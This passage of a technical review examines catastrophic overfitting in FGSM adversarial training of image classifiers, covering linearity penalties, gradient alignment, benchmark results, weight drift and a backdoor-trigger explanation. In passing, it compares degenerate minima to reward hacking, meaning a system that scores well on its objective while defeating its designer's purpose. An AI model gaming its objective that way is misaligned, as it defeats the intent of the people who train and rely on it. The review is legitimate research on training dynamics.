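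None of these penalties matched multi-step training. In experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues at $16/255$, ten-step PGD training reached 24.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the networks trained with linearity penalties were between six and eight points lower. CURE (18.25%) did slightly better than GradAlign (17.46%), so GradAlign's lead in the earlier table may not hold under a stronger attack and a different set-up.

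### What else a penalty changes

A penalty changes the weights, which alters more than one property of the network, so it is hard to tell which property prevents the collapse. For example, the gradient-norm penalty does not compare the loss or its gradient at two points, yet it prevented the collapse at $8/255$, with robust accuracy less than one point below GradAlign's. Accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish between two explanations for this. Shorter gradients may protect the network, and linearity penalties may work by shortening them. It is equally possible that local linearity protects the network and that the gradient-norm penalty works by increasing it. In a ReLU network, the Hessian of the loss is quadratic in the derivatives of the class scores, so halving those derivatives divides the curvature by four if the predicted probabilities stay the same.

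Still, several results suggest that local linearity itself prevents catastrophic overfitting. GradAlign ignores the length of the gradient, yet it was the most successful of the three penalties at $16/255$, where the gradient-norm penalty became unreliable. GradAlign also didn't improve training that was stable without it, which is hard to explain if it is just a good general regularizer. ELLE-A works even though it applies its full strength only when the linearization error jumps.

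At $16/255$, GradAlign lowered clean accuracy from 73.76% to 58.46%, but ten-step PGD training had a similar clean accuracy of 60.28%. Most of the drop therefore seems to be what usually accompanies robustness at this $\epsilon$, which makes it a less serious confound. A better-controlled experiment would compare networks with equal gradient norms and equal clean accuracy that differ only in how linear their loss is.

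The penalties are good evidence that non-linearity is part of the causal chain leading to catastrophic overfitting, but even a penalty that affected only non-linearity could not show where that chain begins. If some other change in the network makes the loss non-linear, and the non-linearity then makes FGSM ineffective, preventing the non-linearity would stop the collapse just as well as preventing the earlier change.

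### A network that recovers with alignment near zero

The main evidence that local linearity is not necessary comes from Sivashankar and Selvam's *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2022). They trained a network with two convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 62,000 weights on CIFAR-10, using FGSM at $\epsilon=16/255$. They compared training without a penalty, with GradAlign, with a penalty that pushes the weight matrices of the fully connected layers toward orthogonality, and with both penalties.

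Without GradAlign, gradient alignment fell considerably while accuracy under ten-step PGD kept rising. Robustness later declined and then recovered, from about epoch 20 to epoch 60 without any penalty and from about epoch 10 to epoch 30 with the orthogonality penalty. After the recovery, alignment was almost zero. With GradAlign, alignment stayed high and robustness never declined. Sivashankar and Selvam conclude that high local linearity is probably sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but not necessary.

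The timing is the strongest part of this result. In ResNet-18 and the network with four filters, alignment and PGD accuracy dropped together, which left open whether a network could lose alignment and keep its PGD accuracy. This network apparently did so for many epochs, and its robustness kept growing, which should not have happened if low alignment always disabled FGSM at once.

The experiment covers only one small architecture, and Sivashankar and Selvam do not report how the results vary between random seeds. They tested on 1,000 images, so an accuracy of 20%, for example, would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. That is enough to obscure a slow rise, though it matters less for a decline and recovery lasting 40 epochs. They also acknowledge that the network cannot match the performance of larger ones, and low robustness would limit how large a drop the experiment could show.

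The decline may not have been catastrophic overfitting. Sivashankar and Selvam describe it as double descent, a pattern in which the test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues. Double descent concerns generalization to new images, so measuring accuracy under PGD on the training images would help distinguish the two.

Some of the robustness recovered under PGD may be gradient masking. PGD follows gradients, so it is least reliable when they change direction from one point in the ball to the next, as an alignment near zero indicates they do. Only a stronger attack such as AutoAttack could rule out masking.

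Very high alignment is clearly not necessary, because alignment also declined, gradually, under PGD training on CIFAR-10 and under FGSM training on ImageNet, and those networks stayed robust. The stronger conclusion, that a network can stay robust with almost no alignment, rests on this one experiment.

### Whether FGSM can work when alignment is low

Low average alignment does not rule out an effective FGSM step. Suppose that at the clean image the loss has the same derivative $a>0$ for all 3,072 pixel values, and that it is curved in only the first of them:

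$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)=a\sum_{i=1}^{3072}\delta_i-\tfrac12\,k\,\delta_1^2,\qquad k\epsilon=1920\,a .$$

At a random point in the ball, the derivative for the first pixel value is usually hundreds of times as large as the others, so it mostly determines the gradient's direction. The mean alignment is 0.12, as low as in the collapsed four-filter network. But FGSM moves the other 3,071 values in the right direction and raises the loss by $2112\,a\epsilon$, 69% of the largest possible increase.

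The result is very different if the loss bends upward, with curvature of the same size, along a direction that is perpendicular to the gradient and gives all pixel values weights of equal size, positive or negative. The alignment is about 0.15, almost the same as before. FGSM gains $3072\,a\epsilon$, exactly as the linear approximation predicts, but the best perturbation gains about 960 times as much.

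So FGSM can be either strong or ineffective when alignment is near zero. It can be strong only if the curvature involves very few pixel values, which seems unlikely in a convolutional network because its filters respond to patches all over the image. In most real networks, low alignment probably means that FGSM falls well short of the maximum.

That need not make the network vulnerable, because the size of $a$ matters too. If the loss is almost flat, 960 times a tiny increase may still be too small to change the predicted class. Sivashankar and Selvam's small network could have recovered because its loss surface was shallow, even though it was irregular in direction. Comparing the clean, FGSM and PGD losses image by image after the recovery would show whether FGSM was finding nearly the worst perturbations, whether there were no harmful ones to find, or whether PGD was missing them as well.

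### Linearity penalties in a current comparison

The robust accuracies from 2020 to 2024 are now historical. They are useful for comparing networks within one experiment, but training recipes have changed too much for them to show how the methods rank today. Pan and Yao retrained all the methods in their 2026 benchmark under identical conditions, with 100 epochs, label smoothing and an average of the weights over the course of training. GradAlign's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 44.54% at $8/255$ in the original paper and is 47.99% in the benchmark. (The benchmark paper does not state $\epsilon$, though the scores are typical of $8/255$.)

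The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a selection of the methods, averaged over three runs, and the training time on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 min |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 49 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 min |
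| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 min |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |

FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradient information gathered earlier in training, and LIET removes label information that the network could exploit. Neither penalizes non-linearity, yet both beat GradAlign on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 they train in less than half the time. N-FGSM, which only adds noise, matches GradAlign on CIFAR-10 in a third of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took ten hours and PGD training eight, so the penalty eliminated the speed advantage of single-step attacks. NuAT is a less clear case because it penalizes changes in the network's output near each image. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that this pushes the network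 toward being locally constant, which is a special case of local linearity.

A linearity penalty is therefore not necessary for robust single-step training, but linearity itself may still be. Pan and Yao do not measure linearity, and a method can keep the loss surface smooth without an explicit penalty, as N-FGSM appears to do.

The benchmark also gives limited evidence about *lasting* robustness, because for each run Pan and Yao keep the version of the network that had the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. This form of early stopping explains how plain FGSM can score 37.28%, and it can hide a later collapse in any of the methods.

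ELLE's failure was visible under AutoAttack, where a mean accuracy of 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs would fit two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. If the run at 3% was also the weakest under PGD, the published averages imply that it scored roughly 47% with ten steps and 37% with 50. This does not refute the claim that local linearity is sufficient, because nobody knows whether that network's loss was still nearly linear, and such a large gap between PGD and AutoAttack suggests that it was not. ELLE's penalty depends on the scale of the loss, which label smoothing changes, so a penalty strength that worked in the original experiments may have been too weak in these. The failed run also shows that ten-step PGD, the attack used to obtain the evidence against necessity, can badly overestimate a network's robustness.

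## Why the loss surface becomes non-linear during training

Linearity penalties can prevent catastrophic overfitting, but their success doesn't explain why the loss becomes non-linear without them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues noted in 2022 that earlier studies had reported the non-linearity but not identified its cause. They proposed that curvature grows because the network has to combine overlapping features of the data. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the training objective, random movements of the weights, or the label information in FGSM perturbations.

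### Two ways to lower the one-step loss

The explanation based on the training objective is older than the term "catastrophic overfitting". Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, observed that single-step training replaces the worst-case loss with a different objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}}(\theta),\,y;\,\theta)\big]$$

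The weights $\theta$ affect this loss through both the network that classifies the perturbed image and the attack that perturbs it. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore bring the loss close to zero in two ways. It can be robust, so that no allowed perturbation causes a high loss. Or its loss surface can be so non-linear that the single step ends at a harmless point, although harmful perturbations exist elsewhere in the ball. Tramèr and colleagues call the non-linear solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective while defeating the designer's purpose.

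Their evidence comes from Inception v3, a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet against Step-LL attacks with $\epsilon$ up to $16/256$. Step-LL is a variant of FGSM that moves the image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table compares this network with an ordinarily trained one. Both misclassify 22.0% of clean images.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Step-LL training |
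|---|---|---|
| Step-LL loss as a share of the multi-step loss | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under Step-LL after a random step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Error under a two-step attack | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Step-LL training cut the error under its own attack by 43 points, but most of this gain disappeared when the attack took a random step before computing its gradient. Against the Step-LL network, a random step followed by a gradient step was stronger than two gradient steps. The gradient at the clean image was therefore a worse direction for the first step than a random one. Its norm had also grown, so a flat loss does not explain why the original attack failed.

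The perturbations had become weaker against other networks too. When Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary Inception ResNet v2, an ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 42.1% of them. It misclassified only 35.1% of those made on an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. Adversarial training had therefore weakened the attack, not just made the network more resistant to it. But these measurements were taken on fully trained networks, so they don't show when the masking arose or whether it arose suddenly.

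### How weight updates can bend the surface

Gradient descent need not move toward a degenerate minimum just because one exists. The FGSM perturbation depends on the weights only through the signs of the input gradient, and the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it is defined. The weight update therefore treats the perturbation as fixed. It lowers the loss at the corner FGSM has just reached, but does not directly push FGSM toward a less harmful corner.

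In the earlier quadratic model, an update can reduce the loss at that corner by lowering the clean loss, shrinking the input gradient or curving the loss surface downward along the step. Only this curvature makes the linear prediction misleading. As it grows, it can also change the direction of gradients near the image, so a later FGSM step may go in a different direction.

This incentive exists from the first update, yet FGSM training often works for many epochs. Early on, lowering the clean loss and shrinking the gradient may reduce the FGSM loss more than bending the surface does. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the collapse as a shortcut that lets the network avoid learning complex robust features. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that the network becomes more capable of overfitting as training continues, especially at a small learning rate. Both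 ideas are plausible, but a direct test would measure how much of each reduction in the FGSM loss comes from bending the surface.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the role of the objective with ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from other networks with fixed weights and so don't depend on the weights being trained. With two such networks, the Step-LL loss rose from 7% to 13% of the multi-step loss. With three, it reached 18%, almost the same as after ordinary training.

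This supports the incentive argument, because masking decreased once bending the surface could no longer weaken every training attack. The examples also became more varied, but Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the fixed networks. Reducing the masking did not make the trained networks robust to multi-step attacks that used their own gradients.

### A weakening attack

Once FGSM begins to miss harmful perturbations, the features that protect against them do less to lower the training loss. The network can then trade some of this protection for higher accuracy on clean images, and its loss can become more non-linear without a penalty, which weakens FGSM further. Teymourian and colleagues describe the same feedback, in which steps that overshoot produce weak examples and training on these examples can distort the loss surface even more.

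The feedback should eventually slow down, because the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct class. The derivative with respect to the correct class score has size $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of that class. This is 0.7 at $p_y=0.3$ and 0.01 at $p_y=0.99$. Once the network classifies nearly all FGSM examples with confidence, training does little to bend the surface further or to straighten it. This would help explain why collapsed networks rarely recover.

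Training losses offer some evidence of a gradual weakening. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) sorted adversarial training examples by their loss. Under FGSM with a random start, most losses were between 1 and 3.5 in the first epochs, and the number below 0.5 grew until the collapse. FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from accumulated earlier perturbations, showed a different trend and did not collapse in this experiment. Losses also fall when a network learns normally, so the contrast with FGSM-MEP is better evidence than the trend itself. But FGSM-MEP also penalizes changes in the network's predictions, which could explain the difference.

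Interventions provide stronger evidence. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that the collapse disappeared when training discouraged examples on which the attack lowers the loss. But the approach isn't reliable everywhere. In benchmark results that Pan reprints, a method based on it averaged 8.74% AutoAttack accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.65 percentage points.

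*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* describes an experiment that interrupts the feedback by temporarily strengthening the attack. The network trained on plain FGSM examples, switching to PGD for a few batches whenever it collapsed. It ended up robust after several cycles of collapse and recovery, whereas FGSM with a random start and no PGD batches collapsed after about 15,000 batches. A few PGD batches were enough to move the weights out of the collapsed state, but the repeated collapses suggest that FGSM training kept leading back to that state.

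### Changes within an epoch

Testing whether the attack weakens before robustness disappears requires measurements within an epoch, because curves with one point per epoch cannot show the order. Pan trained ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$, using the benchmark set-up of Pan and Yao, in which an epoch has about 383 batches. In three runs, the FGSM–PGD cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped. The main drop in accuracy took 75 batches.

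If both attacks move every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, a fall in the cosine from 0.79 to 0.32 means that the share of values they move in opposite directions rises from about 10% to 34%. FGSM and PGD can therefore diverge considerably before average robustness drops. This agrees with the shorter lead of about 50 updates that Teymourian and colleagues observed.

The cosine may start to fall closer to the collapse than Pan's curves suggest, because Pan smoothed them and smoothing can spread a sudden drop over neighbouring batches. In a run with checkpoints every 100 batches, the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint and 0.00 at the next, while PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. The decline in that run could not have started 200 batches before the collapse.

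The average also hides differences between images. Of the initially robust images, 16% lost robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. For these images, the loss of robustness probably overlapped with the decline in the cosine. The network had tended to classify them by a small margin even without an attack.

### Drift without a restoring force

Pan attributes the collapse to weights that wander in directions the training loss barely registers. The benchmark code keeps a running average $\bar w$ of the weights, into which each new set of weights $w$ enters with a share of 0.05%. Pan took twelve pairs of $\bar w$ and $w$ from around the collapse, one every 100 batches, and tested networks along the straight line between them:

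$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

The attack was recomputed at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along all twelve lines. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, and the steepest part of the drop began at $\alpha\approx0.6$ to $0.8$.

Pan infers that training cannot undo the change. If $\mathcal L$ is the training loss, $\eta$ the learning rate and $v$ a direction in weight space, the expected movement along $v$ in one update of stochastic gradient descent is

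$$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L\cdot v .$$

When the loss hardly changes along $v$, the gradient barely pushes the weights back if they move in that direction. Noise from the random choice of batches can then move the weights along $v$ until the model is no longer robust.

Without a force to pull them back, the weights do not return, but this does not explain why they move away in the first place. Pure noise is equally likely to push them along $v$ or $-v$, and the typical distance it moves them grows only with the square root of the number of updates. The collapse began after more than 7,000 updates and took 75 batches. Slow drift could still produce a sudden collapse if robustness disappears beyond some threshold, as the steep drop along the lines suggests. But random drift does not easily explain why the resulting network so regularly has higher clean and FGSM accuracy.

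### Whether the training loss stays flat

The incentive account predicts a lower training loss after the collapse, but Pan found no improvement at the collapsed end of the lines. Other measurements fit the account better. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw FGSM accuracy jump on both training and test images, and the FGSM loss fell in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network. Accuracy can rise without the loss falling if changes in confidence offset the gain, but that is unlikely for such a large jump.

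Pan's own description also supports this. After the collapse, FGSM has almost no effect and clean accuracy is higher, so the loss on FGSM examples should be close to the clean loss. In a robust network, the loss on FGSM examples is normally well above the clean loss. Several features of the measurement could hide the expected gain.

Most importantly, each line runs from the running average $\bar w$ to the current weights $w$, not from the weights before the collapse to those after it. Averaging removes noise from individual updates and often lowers the loss. Moving from $\bar w$ to $w$ restores that noise, which can raise the loss, while the collapse lowers it, so the two effects may roughly cancel. The six pairs from before the collapse could show the effect of noise alone, but the 7.5% range covers all twelve pairs.

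Label smoothing also makes percentage changes in the loss look small. Pan and Yao use label smoothing of 0.4, which gives some of the target probability to incorrect classes. With ten classes, the smoothed loss cannot fall below about 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. If the loss is 1.9, for example, a change of 7.5% is 0.14, almost a third of the 0.46 that training could still remove. PGD accuracy has no such floor, so comparing percentage changes in loss and accuracy exaggerates the contrast. Comparing the FGSM loss with the PGD loss would be fairer.

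The checkpoints could also understate the eventual gain, if the FGSM loss continues to fall after the last one. The six later pairs cover only about 500 batches, and the first comes from a network that still has 11% PGD accuracy. An experiment would avoid both this problem and the comparison with an average if it tracked the FGSM loss of the current weights on a fixed set of training images, from well before the collapse to several epochs after it.

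Recalibrating batch normalization is less likely to explain the result. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using stored means and variances, which no longer fit once weights are averaged. Pan recomputed them on 4,096 training images before each evaluation, because the averaged network otherwise performed no better than chance. This recalibration can't have created the collapse, which also appears in ordinary training curves. But it may improve the networks between the two ends of a line, so the flat path was found only for recalibrated networks.

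### Why the average survives and when resets fail

The running average kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout the collapse. Pan argues that random drift cancels out in the average, but the supporting calculation is inconsistent because it assumes the drift is stationary, which makes the average settle, and also lets the drift grow with time. In an ordinary random walk, the average position also wanders, with about a third of the variance of the final position.

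A simpler explanation is that the running average lags behind the weights. The most recent 100 updates contribute only 4.9% of the average, so it would remain robust through such a short collapse whatever the cause. Lag cannot explain everything, though, because the average never collapsed during training in seven of the benchmark's eleven collapsed CIFAR-10 runs. In the other four, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights did. It also collapsed in all nine CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could check.

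As a safeguard, Pan resets the weights to the average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. With a method that penalizes differences between the class scores of clean and attacked images, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none did with them. The four runs with resets enabled averaged 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy, and only one of them needed a reset. The timing of the reset mattered. In a test with a ten-point threshold, it came one epoch later and the run ended at 7.94%.

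Resetting to the average did not save plain FGSM training. Pan acknowledges that the drift in FGSM training has a persistent bias, which moves the average too. Resetting gave 38.34% AutoAttack accuracy, about the same as selecting the best averaged network in the benchmark. When Pan removed the limit on the number of resets, the rule triggered 68 times in 100 epochs. Pulling the network toward the average gently and continuously ended at 0.00%.

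This admission considerably weakens the drift account, because the assumption of unbiased drift fails in plain FGSM training, where Pan documents the collapse most closely. The timing and the flat paths were both measured there. The incentive account predicts a persistent bias, though another systematic force could also produce one.

The successful resets are inconclusive because returning to robust weights should help regardless of why training left them. Resetting to unaveraged weights saved before the collapse would show whether the averaging itself matters.

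### Perturbations as backdoor triggers

A different explanation builds on the label information that FGSM perturbations can carry. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to training images so that the network later assigns any image with that pattern to a chosen class. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for the correct class and that the network learns to recognize it through a separate pathway.

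To test this, they added a penalty that pushes each FGSM perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=16/255$, the penalty raised the final accuracy of FGSM training with a random start from 0.00% to 21.00% under 50-step PGD. But the penalty as written depends on the weights only through gradient signs, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A working implementation presumably replaces the signs with something smoother. Backpropagating through the input gradient could then regularize the loss surface as well as remove triggers.

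Other measurements fit the trigger idea less well. In the stable network, perturbations for different classes formed separate groups, but in the collapsed network they overlapped almost completely. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation, and they leave extracting the triggers to future work. A much more direct test would be to add an extracted trigger to images of other classes and check whether the network predicts the trigger's class.

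They also found abnormally large weights in collapsed networks, similar to the growing Laplace filter in the four-filter network. They prevented the collapse in all three runs at $16/255$ with a penalty that becomes strong when a weight differs from the layer's average weight size by more than about ten times that average. Final accuracy was 22.70% under 50-step PGD and 15.70% under AutoAttack. Ordinary L2 regularization, which penalizes all large weights, failed. Clipping extreme weights helped only partly, and collapse recurred. Networks trained with GradAlign also collapsed in all three runs, although the method had worked at this $\epsilon$ in its original set-up.

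The outlier penalty is good evidence that extreme weights contribute to the collapse in this setting. It does not show that they form a backdoor, because large weights could also contribute by making the loss strongly curved. Extreme weights also do not seem to be the only cause, because Pan found that the change was spread widely across the network. Restoring the fifth of the weight tensors (the network's blocks of weights) that had changed most raised PGD accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

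Zhao and colleagues could often restore stable training with one epoch of fine-tuning on clean images, but they report that the collapse tended to return. Like the repeated collapses after PGD batches, this suggests that whatever drives training toward collapse persists. They attribute the collapse to the limited range of directions available to a single-step attack. Their comparison gives this explanation little support, because FGSM perturbations within a class were less similar to one another than PGD perturbations were.

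### Causes and competing explanations

The incentive argument and feature interaction are compatible explanations of the non-linearity. Combining features could produce the early rise in curvature that also occurs under PGD training, while the one-step objective could explain why curvature then rises sharply only under FGSM. The feedback between a weaker attack and a less linear surface explains why the rise accelerates, but something else has to start the feedback.

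Weight drift and the incentive argument are alternative explanations of why the weights move. Weight drift is compatible with the claim that non-linearity makes FGSM fail, and the decline in the FGSM–PGD cosine before the collapse supports that claim. The incentive argument currently explains more than weight drift, because it predicts both the rise in FGSM accuracy and a persistent bias in the weights.

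The backdoor account competes more directly with gradient misalignment as an explanation of high FGSM accuracy. It holds that the network succeeds because the perturbation reveals the label, even if the attack would otherwise have been harmful. But a linear loss would rise along the FGSM step, so if adding the trigger lowers the loss, the surface must still be non-linear. Learning the trigger would also reduce the one-step loss, so the backdoor could be a form of the degenerate minimum.

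Training with different batch sizes could help show whether the collapse is driven by noise in the weight updates or by the training objective. Each run would start from the same weights, shortly before a collapse, and use the same learning rate. Larger batches would make each update less noisy without changing its expected direction. If noise drives the collapse, larger batches should delay or prevent it. If the objective drives it, the weights should still move in much the same direction, and the collapse should come after a similar number of updates.
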